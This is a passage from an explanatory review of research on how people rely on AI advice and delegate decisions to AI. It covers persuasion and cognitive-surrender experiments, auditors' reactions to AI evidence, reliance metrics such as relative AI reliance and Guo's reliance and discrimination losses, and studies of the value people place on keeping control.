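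Whether people prefer human or algorithmic advice also depends on the task. In earlier experiments that Logg and colleagues review, people relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Preferring human advice on matters of taste, or on decisions with serious personal consequences, does not contradict preferring algorithms for numerical estimates.

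### Advisors with a track record

If people trust algorithms at first and lose that trust when they see mistakes, both findings could be right. Jones and colleagues' experiments can test this because participants dealt with the same advisor five times. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer they assigned, true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant.

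In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. Even 61% was significantly above the chance rate, which averaged about 40%.

In the second experiment, participants did not learn the correct answers, and the three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and confirmed the result with questions that participants had answered confidently and correctly. With feedback, the reliable model persuaded 67% and the unreliable one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

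In the second experiment, participants without feedback still rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They followed its final answer just as often, possibly because they were unsure of the final question and had nothing better to go on. A questionnaire alone would therefore have overstated how cautiously they behaved.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. When the advisor contradicted them in the first conversation, 83% of participants came to agree with GPT-5, compared with 50% for human advisors. By the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right, but 55% if it had been wrong half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. People relied more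 on the AI at first, and its record affected them more. This roughly fits the idea that algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are two stages of the same process.

However, the comparison does not isolate people's attitude to machines. The researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was human. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% thought their advisor was an AI, but so did 53% of those who talked to a person. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it presumably knew more physics than most of them. Participants may simply have responded to better arguments. To measure the effect of the source alone, researchers have to give identical advice under different labels.

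Most conversational AI systems are not instructed to defend wrong answers, so these persuasion rates are probably higher than an ordinary assistant's would be when it makes an accidental error. The result about feedback is more likely to apply to ordinary assistants, because people often ask them about things they cannot check themselves.

### Cognitive surrender

In the judge-advisor design, all participants have to think about the question first, and all of them then see the advice. Outside the laboratory, people can skip either step. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants do the same by giving them an on-screen chatbot that they could consult as much as they liked, or not at all, while answering questions.

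Shaw and Nave used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

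The first study had 359 participants, of whom 238 had access to the chatbot. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They consulted it on 52.8% of the problems for which it would have given a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such problems (0.528 × 0.798).

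Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer without evaluating it critically. But they did not record participants' answers before the chatbot was consulted, so the 79.8% does not measure how often people changed their answers. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that people tend to give anyway. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and heard the same from the chatbot counts as having followed it.

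The accuracy figures better measure the harm done by the wrong answers. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by an average of 14.3 percentage points across all problems, including those on which participants did not consult the chatbot.

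If the chatbot had no effect on people who did not open it, all of that loss came from the 52.8% of problems on which they did. This assumption seems reasonable, since participants in the second study who used the chatbot once or never were about as accurate as people answering without it. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives about 27, so people who consulted a wrong chatbot lost a correct answer roughly 27% of the time, which is serious but far below 79.8%.

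Shaw and Nave's experiments also do not show directly that people stopped thinking. They classified every wrong answer that people followed as surrender. Across all three studies, this happened on 73.2% of the occasions when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. These cases include people who worked through the problem and made the usual mistake. Perhaps more worrying, participants with the chatbot in the first study rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

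Following the chatbot may also have been sensible. Participants in the first study had no feedback to show them how unreliable it was, and many probably knew GPT-4o as a system that usually gets short problems right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. Their design shows that people who defer will share the system's errors, and in this case most did not notice them.

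The second study, with 485 participants, gave some of them only 30 seconds per problem. Those with the time limit followed wrong answers about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%), so haste does not seem to be the main explanation.

In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. The study cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback, because participants got both or neither. However, Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback has a large effect by itself.

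The rewarded participants rejected more answers and did better overall, but their accuracy still fell at least as much as the others' when the chatbot was wrong. Rewards and feedback raised people's accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, the rewarded participants solved 45.5% of problems, nearly 19 points below their accuracy without it. For the others, the gap was about 12 points.

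Shaw and Nave also asked people how much they trusted AI, with three questions based on the scale by Jian and colleagues. In the first study, a person whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This is some evidence that trust ratings can predict reliance when people have a real decision to make. But participants filled in the scale after the task, so relying on the chatbot may have led them to report more trust.

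### Financial auditors and contradictory evidence

Students solving puzzles have little at stake, but investors depend on the judgements of financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are accurate. Some figures in those accounts can only be estimated, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans. An auditor may ask a specialist for an independent estimate, and audit firms are building AI systems to do the same.

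In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate. Some auditors believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others believed it came from a human specialist. Those who believed it came from the AI system proposed smaller adjustments to the estimate.

The size of the adjustment works much like the weight of advice, with management's estimate in place of the participant's first answer. Suppose management expects to lose $10 million on loans and the contrary evidence points to $14 million. An auditor who proposes adding $3 million has moved three quarters of the way to the new figure, and one who proposes $2 million has moved half the way. If the auditors differ only in who supplied their evidence, the source explains the $1 million difference between their adjustments.

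Commerford and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, which they define as discounting advice from a computer more than identical advice from a person. This definition is broader than the effect that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because it doesn't require people to have seen the computer make a mistake. The result is also the opposite of algorithm appreciation, even though estimating numbers is part of an auditor's job. The effect was stronger when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs, perhaps because auditors found such an estimate harder to challenge with only a computer's advice to support them.

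*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use the source of evidence, human or non-human, as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence. If so, evidence that prompts them to look more closely should reduce the source's influence.

The way a firm describes its AI system also matters. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a later study by two of the same researchers, Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, which found that how an algorithm's adaptability was described influenced how much people relied on its estimates. Two experiments could therefore give participants the same number from "an AI system" and get different results because one described a fixed formula and the other a system that learns.

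Professional liability gives auditors a reason to care about more than accuracy. Investors can sue an auditor who approves misleading accounts, and regulators can impose penalties. An auditor must be able to explain a decision years later to people who know how things turned out. A human specialist can explain the reasoning and share some of the blame, while an AI system can do neither. An auditor might consider both sources equally accurate and still adjust less on the AI's evidence because the adjustment would be harder to defend.

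Liability can also push auditors towards following the AI. If management's estimate proves badly wrong, the audit file will show that the auditor had contrary evidence and acted on only part of it. A cautious auditor might follow the AI to avoid that risk, even while doubting it. Researchers can't infer either motive from the size of an adjustment. They could separate the motives by keeping the evidence the same and varying who would answer for an error, or by asking auditors privately which figure they believe. If an auditor's private estimate is higher than the figure they propose, a concern other than accuracy is affecting the proposal.

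### Long answers in free text

Much of what people ask language models for is not a single number, like an auditor's adjustment, or the one right answer to a question, as in the Cognitive Reflection Test. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, most research on reliance on AI advice used systems that predict a single label, and the few studies of language models mostly asked people to judge whether statements were true. A model asked to choose between two options may instead argue for both or decline to recommend either. If a user accepts a model's argument for one option but chooses the other, it is unclear whether they relied on the model.

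Partial use is just as hard to classify. Someone who asks for help with a business plan might keep the structure, delete a paragraph, rewrite the introduction and leave the sales forecast unchanged. A researcher could count reliance by the word, the sentence or the idea, and get three different results. There may also be no initial plan to compare with, because the person asked the model before making one. In a long conversation, early replies can shape what the user asks next, so the model may also influence the user's own later contributions.

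Jones and colleagues avoided the problem by letting people talk freely and then making them choose between two answers. This gives a clear switch rate but doesn't record what people learned during the conversation. In one conversation, a human advisor used mistaken reasoning to argue for the correct answer, and the participant accepted it. The researchers recorded a successful switch to the correct answer, although the participant may have left with a false belief about why it was correct.

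Reasons matter even more when a question has no correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisors that may share their decision, their value-based reasoning, both or neither. For example, a person deciding whether to report a friend's misconduct might receive a recommendation they agree with, based on values they reject. The switch rate cannot show whether they noticed this conflict, because they already agree with the recommendation and have no reason to switch. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

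Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a model's text remains in the user's final version, for example with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Software can calculate this for thousands of documents, but the number of changes is a poor measure of their importance. If a doctor corrects one wrong dose in a long letter, the edit distance is almost zero, even though she has checked the most dangerous part. It is very high for a student who rewrites every sentence of an essay but keeps its false central claim. Comparing the texts by meaning would work better for the student's essay, but could still give the doctor's correction little weight.

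Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions. These records show how much checking someone did, which can't be seen in the finished text. They also need careful interpretation, since an expert may recognise a correct answer without opening a source, and a novice may open five without understanding them.

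## Scoring whether reliance was appropriate

The weight of advice and the switch rate measure how much people follow an AI system's advice, but not whether following it helped them. A person who accepts 90% of a system's answers may be relying on it well or badly, depending on which 10% they reject.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, illustrate this with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI system that gets seven of them right. Someone who always follows the system gets seven right, and someone who always overrides it gets three right. A person who follows it in seven cases and overrides it in three has an agreement rate of 70%. That person gets all ten right if the three overrides are on the system's mistakes, but only four right if they are on three of its correct answers.

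Overriding a wrong recommendation gains a correct decision, and overriding a right one loses a correct decision. The definitions that Schoeffer and colleagues use therefore imply that

final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides,

with each term expressed as a share of all decisions. People improve on the system whenever their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones, even if they also accept some bad advice. Researchers can use this equation when participants see the advice immediately and never give an answer of their own. But they then cannot tell whether the system talked someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

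### Four outcomes and two ratios

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the judge-advisor design to tell these apart. Like the switch rate, its scores cover only cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

When a person and an AI system disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
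|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch when only the AI is right:

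correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people hold firm when only they are right:

correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Perfect reliance scores 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 and 0, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. A person who ignores the content of the advice and switches at random 60% of the time should score about 0.6 and 0.4. In the last three cases, the two ratios add up to 1. A total above 1 means the person switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, so they have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

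### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 58, only the person is right on 12, only the AI is right on 22, and both are wrong on 8. The person alone would get 70 right and the AI alone 80. The ratios use only the 34 questions on which they disagree. The example assumes the person keeps their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

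A user who always follows the AI gets 80 cases right, including 58 in which the user's own answer was also right. A more selective user switches to the AI's answer in 16 of the 22 cases in which only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 6 of the 12 in which only the user is right. This user also gets 80 right (58 + 16 + 6). The two users have the same accuracy but different ratios of switching and keeping in these cases. The ratios are 1 and 0 for the first user, and 0.73 (16/22) and 0.50 (6/12) for the selective user.

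The selective user can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since 0.73 and 0.50 add up to more than 1, but does no better than a user who always follows the AI. This is because the selective user overrides the AI correctly in 6 cases and wrongly in another 6.

The best possible score is 92, because a user who chooses perfectly between the two answers still gets the 8 questions wrong on which both are mistaken. For any user,

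number right = 58 + 22 × relative AI reliance + 12 × relative self-reliance.

An increase of 0.1 in relative AI reliance adds 2.2 correct answers, while the same increase in relative self-reliance adds 1.2. These gains depend on how often only the AI is right and how often only the person is, so two studies can report the same ratios but very different accuracy.

### Separating two sources of loss

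Researchers often draw contradictory conclusions when people do worse than the AI alone. The shortfall suggests that people should have followed the AI more, but most of their errors may have come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

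Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI, given that its recommendation differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

One method compares the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both the person's and the AI's answers, knows how all of these relate to the truth, and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. The ideal decision-maker's expected score is the benchmark, R. The baseline, R₀, is the expected score of the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The difference, Δ = R − R₀, is the most anyone could expect to gain over the baseline by choosing case by case.

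The appropriate level of reliance is that of the ideal decision-maker. A person overrelies if they rely more than this and underrelies if they rely less. Both terms describe the person's overall rate of reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues use "overreliance" for a single bad switch.

Guo and colleagues then calculate Rᵐ, the best score that anyone could reach at the person's actual reliance level. If B is the person's actual score, the two losses are

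reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ.

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

In the 100 cases, the baseline is 80. If the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right, the benchmark is 92 and Δ is 12. The appropriate reliance level is 22 out of 34, or about 65%. The table shows five users' scores on this basis.

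| User | Right out of 100 | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 70 | 0 | 1 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Selective: follows 16 right and 6 wrong recommendations | 80 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows 22 of the 34 at random | 76.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Follows 20 right and 8 wrong recommendations | 82 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

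The user who always follows the AI and the selective user have the same score for different reasons. The first follows the AI too often. The selective user follows it as often as the ideal decision-maker would (16 + 6 = 22 times), but in the wrong cases. The selective user needs a way to recognise the AI's mistakes, and advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not provide one.

Someone who follows the AI in a random 22 of the 34 disagreements gets about 76.5 right on average (58 + 22 × 22/34 + 12 × 12/34). The selective user's judgement therefore adds about 3.5 correct answers, out of a possible 15.5 at that reliance level.

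The user in the last row follows the AI 28 times, which is more often than the ideal decision-maker does, so this user overrelies by Guo and colleagues' definition. Yet the user outperforms both the AI and the person working alone. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that people can rely on a system imperfectly and still outperform it.

### How good could anyone have been?

The benchmark of 92 assumes that something in each case shows whether the person or the AI is right. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If all the AI's errors were random and nothing showed when the person was likely to be right, the best policy would be to always follow the more accurate party. The benchmark would then equal the baseline of 80, and the selective user would gain nothing by trying to pick out bad advice.

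Most real tasks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the questions are about texts, and the only useful clue is a text's length. Of the 34 disagreements, 20 concern short texts, on which the AI is right 18 times, and 14 concern long texts, on which the person is right 10 times. The best rule is to use the AI's answer on short texts and the person's on long ones, which gives 58 + 18 + 10 = 86 correct answers. Scoring users against 92 would penalise them for errors they had no clues to avoid.

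Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower version of the benchmark. The upper version assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the outcome of every observed case, which makes the benchmark too high when each case is unique. The lower version groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group, then checks the result on data held back from the grouping. They used the upper version for their main results and confirmed their conclusions with the lower one.

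Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from seeing the participants' answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

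The experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants with the AI's help did better than participants or the AI alone, but explanations of its advice made no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations designed to show when the AI is likely to fail might therefore help more than warnings to rely on it less.

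A high discrimination loss does not show whether a person misjudged the AI's chance of being right or their own. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that an intervention meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. Their framework assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not yet cover numerical estimates, for which people often settle somewhere in between.

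### Explanations that increase agreement

Many designers add explanations to AI advice hoping that people will notice its errors. An increase in people's accuracy is weak evidence that this has worked, because people who follow a fairly accurate system more often will usually score higher even if they are no better at noticing its errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised the share of decisions in which people relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

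*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only which features had mattered, and lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and a 95% interval of 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease. Still, we would expect this pattern if examples simply made the AI more persuasive.

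### Class imbalance

The pattern of a system's errors can affect how people rely on it, even if its accuracy stays the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with class imbalance, where some categories are much rarer than others in a system's training data. A system trained mostly on cases of one disease tends to diagnose that disease too often.

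The researchers created artificial patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. They trained one model on equal numbers of each and another on data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue. The first model was right on about 82% of new cases and the second on about 73%. To compare the models' error patterns rather than their accuracy, the researchers selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each. Participants therefore saw two systems that were each right half the time.

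The 46 participants, all living in the United Kingdom, diagnosed 60 patients with each model, answering once before and once after its advice. Relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 with the balanced model and 0.12 with the unbalanced model. Relative self-reliance averaged 0.58 with the balanced model and 0.75 with the unbalanced model.

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the repeated dengue diagnoses and stopped relying on the system, including when it was right. The drop in relative AI reliance fits this explanation, but caution alone does not explain why relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to only 0.87, which is less than random switching would produce. Participants took the unbalanced model's advice 12% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, but gave up their own answer 25% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Because there were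 three diseases to choose from, some of those who gave up a correct answer may have switched to a disease the AI had not suggested.

The instructions may partly explain this result. The researchers told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases reported, but the unbalanced set contained many dengue patients. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis based on vague symptoms. If the artificial patient had dengue, the scoring counted that rejection as incorrect self-reliance. The experiment shows that skewed advice can change both ratios a great deal, but it does not show that participants were unreasonable to resist the advice.

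### Competing definitions of overreliance

Researchers disagree on how to score the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies compared the AI's advice with the person's final answer and ignored the person's initial answer, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two followed Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology's influence on a person was beneficial or harmful and also classify cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

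The labels can be confusing because they differ between papers. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call this "correct AI reliance", while Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance".

The formulas also give different overreliance rates for the same user. The AI is wrong in 20 of the selective user's 100 cases, and the user's final answer matches the AI's in 14 of those 20: 8 in which both were wrong from the start and 6 in which the user switched. The traditional measure therefore gives an overreliance rate of 70%. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 12 cases in which the user was right at first, so their rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list in their appendix divides the same 6 switches by all 34 disagreements, which gives 18%. A reader who didn't check the formulas could think the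 three rates described very different users.

This makes it hard to compare attempts to improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis report that seven studies found a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Techniques that force people to think before accepting advice tended to help, while explanations based on examples or features had no effect overall. Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures. In the meantime, researchers could publish the counts for all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer. Readers could then calculate any of these scores for yes-or-no questions.

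### Cases without a right answer

Every score in this section except the reliance level requires knowing the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that existing measures come mostly from classification tasks with a fixed answer, while generative AI output can be partly correct and more useful to some people than to others. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* raises the same problem for personal and moral advice. The problem also arises when expert analysts make judgements that nobody can check.

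Researchers sometimes use a panel's majority opinion in place of the correct answer. The ratios then measure how closely people's choices match the panel's, which is useful if the panel has good grounds for its opinion. But someone who rejects the AI's advice for a sound reason that the panel missed will count as underrelying.

### Errors with unequal costs

The two ratios weight all errors equally, although a doctor who misses a cancer usually does more harm than one who orders an unnecessary test. Suppose the 100 cases are scans, and a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Of the 12 cases in which only the doctor is right, the AI misses a cancer in 4 and raises a false alarm in 8.

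Suppose a missed cancer carries a penalty of 10 points and a false alarm 1 point. A doctor who always follows the AI misses the 4 cancers and accepts the 8 false alarms, for a penalty of 4 × 10 + 8 = 48. A selective doctor might keep their own correct diagnosis on all 4 cancers and make 12 errors, all false alarms, for a penalty of 12. Both doctors also make the same 8 errors on cases where they and the AI were both wrong, and both get 80 cases right.

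The selective doctor may have kept suspecting cancer in some cases even though the AI disagreed. The ratios would count some of these decisions as incorrect self-reliance, though they were sensible precautions. Guo and colleagues avoid this by measuring lost payoffs rather than numbers of errors, so a researcher can give a missed cancer ten times the weight of a false alarm. The result then depends on the weights. If the doctor and the researcher disagree about how serious a false alarm is, a choice that is right by the doctor's standards can look like a failure to use the AI properly.

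### What agreement conceals

The ratios leave out the 66 cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, including the 8 where both are wrong. Those 8 may be the most dangerous, because agreement can make the person less likely to check the answer.

Leaving out agreements also shrinks the sample. The selective user's relative self-reliance is calculated from 12 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 12 runs from about 25% to 75%. Von Felten and colleagues gave each participant 120 patients partly for this reason, and acknowledge that this many was a burden.

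The remaining cases also vary from person to person. A novice may disagree with the AI on easy questions, where it takes little thought to see that the AI is right. An expert answers those correctly the first time and disagrees mostly on hard ones. The novice could therefore have higher relative AI reliance without being better at judging advice. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people on the same questions and reporting how often their first answers were right.

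### First answers that the AI has already influenced

In the judge-advisor design, people's first answer to each question is supposed to show what they would decide without the AI. It may no longer do so after many questions, because people may have picked up the AI's habits. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, participants who used the unbalanced model diagnosed dengue more and more often, even before they saw its advice on a patient. With the balanced model, they did so less often. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so the result is exploratory.

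Such learning can improve a person's ratios without improving their decisions. Suppose the selective user has absorbed some of the AI's errors. In 4 of the 12 cases in which only the user was right, the user's first answer now matches the AI's wrong one. The user would have switched to the AI's answer in these cases anyway, so the final answers don't change and the user still gets 80 right. But the 4 cases now count as agreements and drop out of the ratio. The user holds firm in 6 of the remaining 8, so relative self-reliance rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The best possible score falls from 92 to 88, which makes the discrimination loss appear smaller too.

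Asking people for a first answer can change what they do. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on that answer, and that many real decisions include no independent human answer before the AI's advice. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's immediately. Those who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. A study that asks for first answers may therefore underestimate how much people misjudge their overall level of reliance when they see the advice straight away.

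A control group that answers the same questions without ever seeing the AI would provide a cleaner comparison. If AI users' first answers drift away from the control group's answers and towards the AI's errors, the AI is influencing them before they see its advice. This comparison shows only an average effect, so researchers cannot use it to tell which of a person's first answers the AI has changed.

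## Experiments on delegating decisions to AI

People who take advice from an AI system see its answer before deciding what to do with it, but people who delegate hand over the decision before seeing the answer, and may never see it. They lose the chance to catch a mistake in the output, so they have to judge beforehand whether the system will do better than they would. A developer who leaves a coding agent to work overnight is in this position.

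In the usual experiment, participants get a series of tasks and either do each one themselves or hand it to the AI. They earn money for every correct answer, whoever gave it. If a correct answer pays w, the participant is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, then delegating changes expected earnings by

w(q − p).

If a correct answer pays $1, a participant who is right 60% of the time gains an average of 15 cents per task by delegating to an AI that is right 75% of the time. Both probabilities vary from task to task, however. The best delegators hand over only the tasks they would get wrong, so they must know which tasks those are.

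### Misjudging one's own ability

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested whether people know this. They recruited 449 people from an online marketplace for small jobs and paid them a base fee plus 5 cents for each photograph they labelled correctly. Everyone saw 100 photographs, each with ten possible labels. Some participants could also press a button to hand a photograph to an image-recognition program. They knew the program's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, which counted as their own.

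Participants without the button labelled 71.7% of the photographs correctly and those with it labelled 74.0% correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The program alone got 77% right, so the average participant with the button would have earned more by delegating every photograph.

The researchers also simulated the program delegating to people. The program kept a photograph if its estimated chance of being right was at least 71.7%, the average human accuracy, and otherwise passed it to a person. These pairs got 87.0% right, close to the 89.9% that a perfect division of the work would have achieved. People and the program clearly had different strengths, but people did not divide the work well when they were the ones delegating.

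The researchers ran a second experiment, with 453 participants, to find the reason. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which photographs to delegate, and another received advice to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. For a third group, the software delegated those photographs automatically. The first group delegated 13% of the photographs and the other two about 34%. Accuracy was only slightly higher with the advice (76.7%) or the automatic rule (77.5%) than without either (74.8%).

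The certainty ratings help explain why the extra delegation improved results so little. People's certainty matched the difficulty of easy photographs, but for photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label, neither certainty nor delegation was clearly related to difficulty. Fügener and colleagues conclude that participants were willing to use the program but lacked metaknowledge, the ability to know what one knows, and so misjudged which photographs they should be unsure about.

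The data are also consistent with some reluctance to delegate. People in the free group labelled some photographs themselves despite giving them the lowest certainty rating and knowing that the program was usually right. They were correct on only 43% of these photographs. Under the automatic rule, participants seem to have reported more certainty than they felt, possibly so that they could label more photographs themselves. Poor metaknowledge is a better explanation for why people delegated the wrong photographs than for why they delegated so few.

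Feedback made little difference to how often people delegated in a further experiment with 289 people. Those who saw the correct answer and the program's answer after each photograph delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 12.0% for those who did not. By contrast, in Jones and colleagues' experiments on advice, feedback made people much less likely to follow an unreliable chatbot. But participants in this experiment labelled little more than half the photographs correctly, and the median participant delegated just one in 100. Some were perhaps not paying enough attention to learn from the feedback.

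### The price of control

People may also keep a decision because they like making it themselves. An experiment can put a price on this preference by varying what participants earn for handing over, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, do with a menu of choices. In a hypothetical menu, every row offers the choice between deciding and delegating, but the bonus for delegating rises from −30 cents in the first row to +30 cents in the last. The row in which a participant starts to delegate gives the smallest bonus, x, for which they will give up the decision. The value they place on control is then

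v = x + w(q − p).

For example, a participant who is right 60% of the time might earn $1 per correct answer and be able to delegate to an AI that is right 75% of the time. If they cared only about money, they would delegate even if it cost them up to 15 cents. If they delegate only once the bonus for doing so reaches 5 cents, they value control at 20 cents.

That calculation assumes the participant knows their own accuracy. Someone who wrongly believed they were right 80% of the time, and had no interest in control, would also start to delegate at 5 cents. Researchers therefore have to ask participants how accurate they expect to be.

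In an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), summarised in the online reference entry *Control premium*, participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on another person to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own beliefs about who would answer correctly, they would have earned most by betting on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

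The alternative in that experiment was another person, so the result doesn't show how people delegate to machines. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, point out that delegation always involves a transfer of power and a loss of control, and that earlier research had already found people delegating too little. To find out whether people are more reluctant to delegate to machines, researchers have to offer both human and machine agents.

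*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which the same participants stated their willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to use algorithms more because they want to decide for themselves than because they distrust AI.

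If people especially distrusted machines, the ranking would have been reversed. But people who overestimate themselves would also underuse both agents, so the comparison alone does not establish how much they value control.

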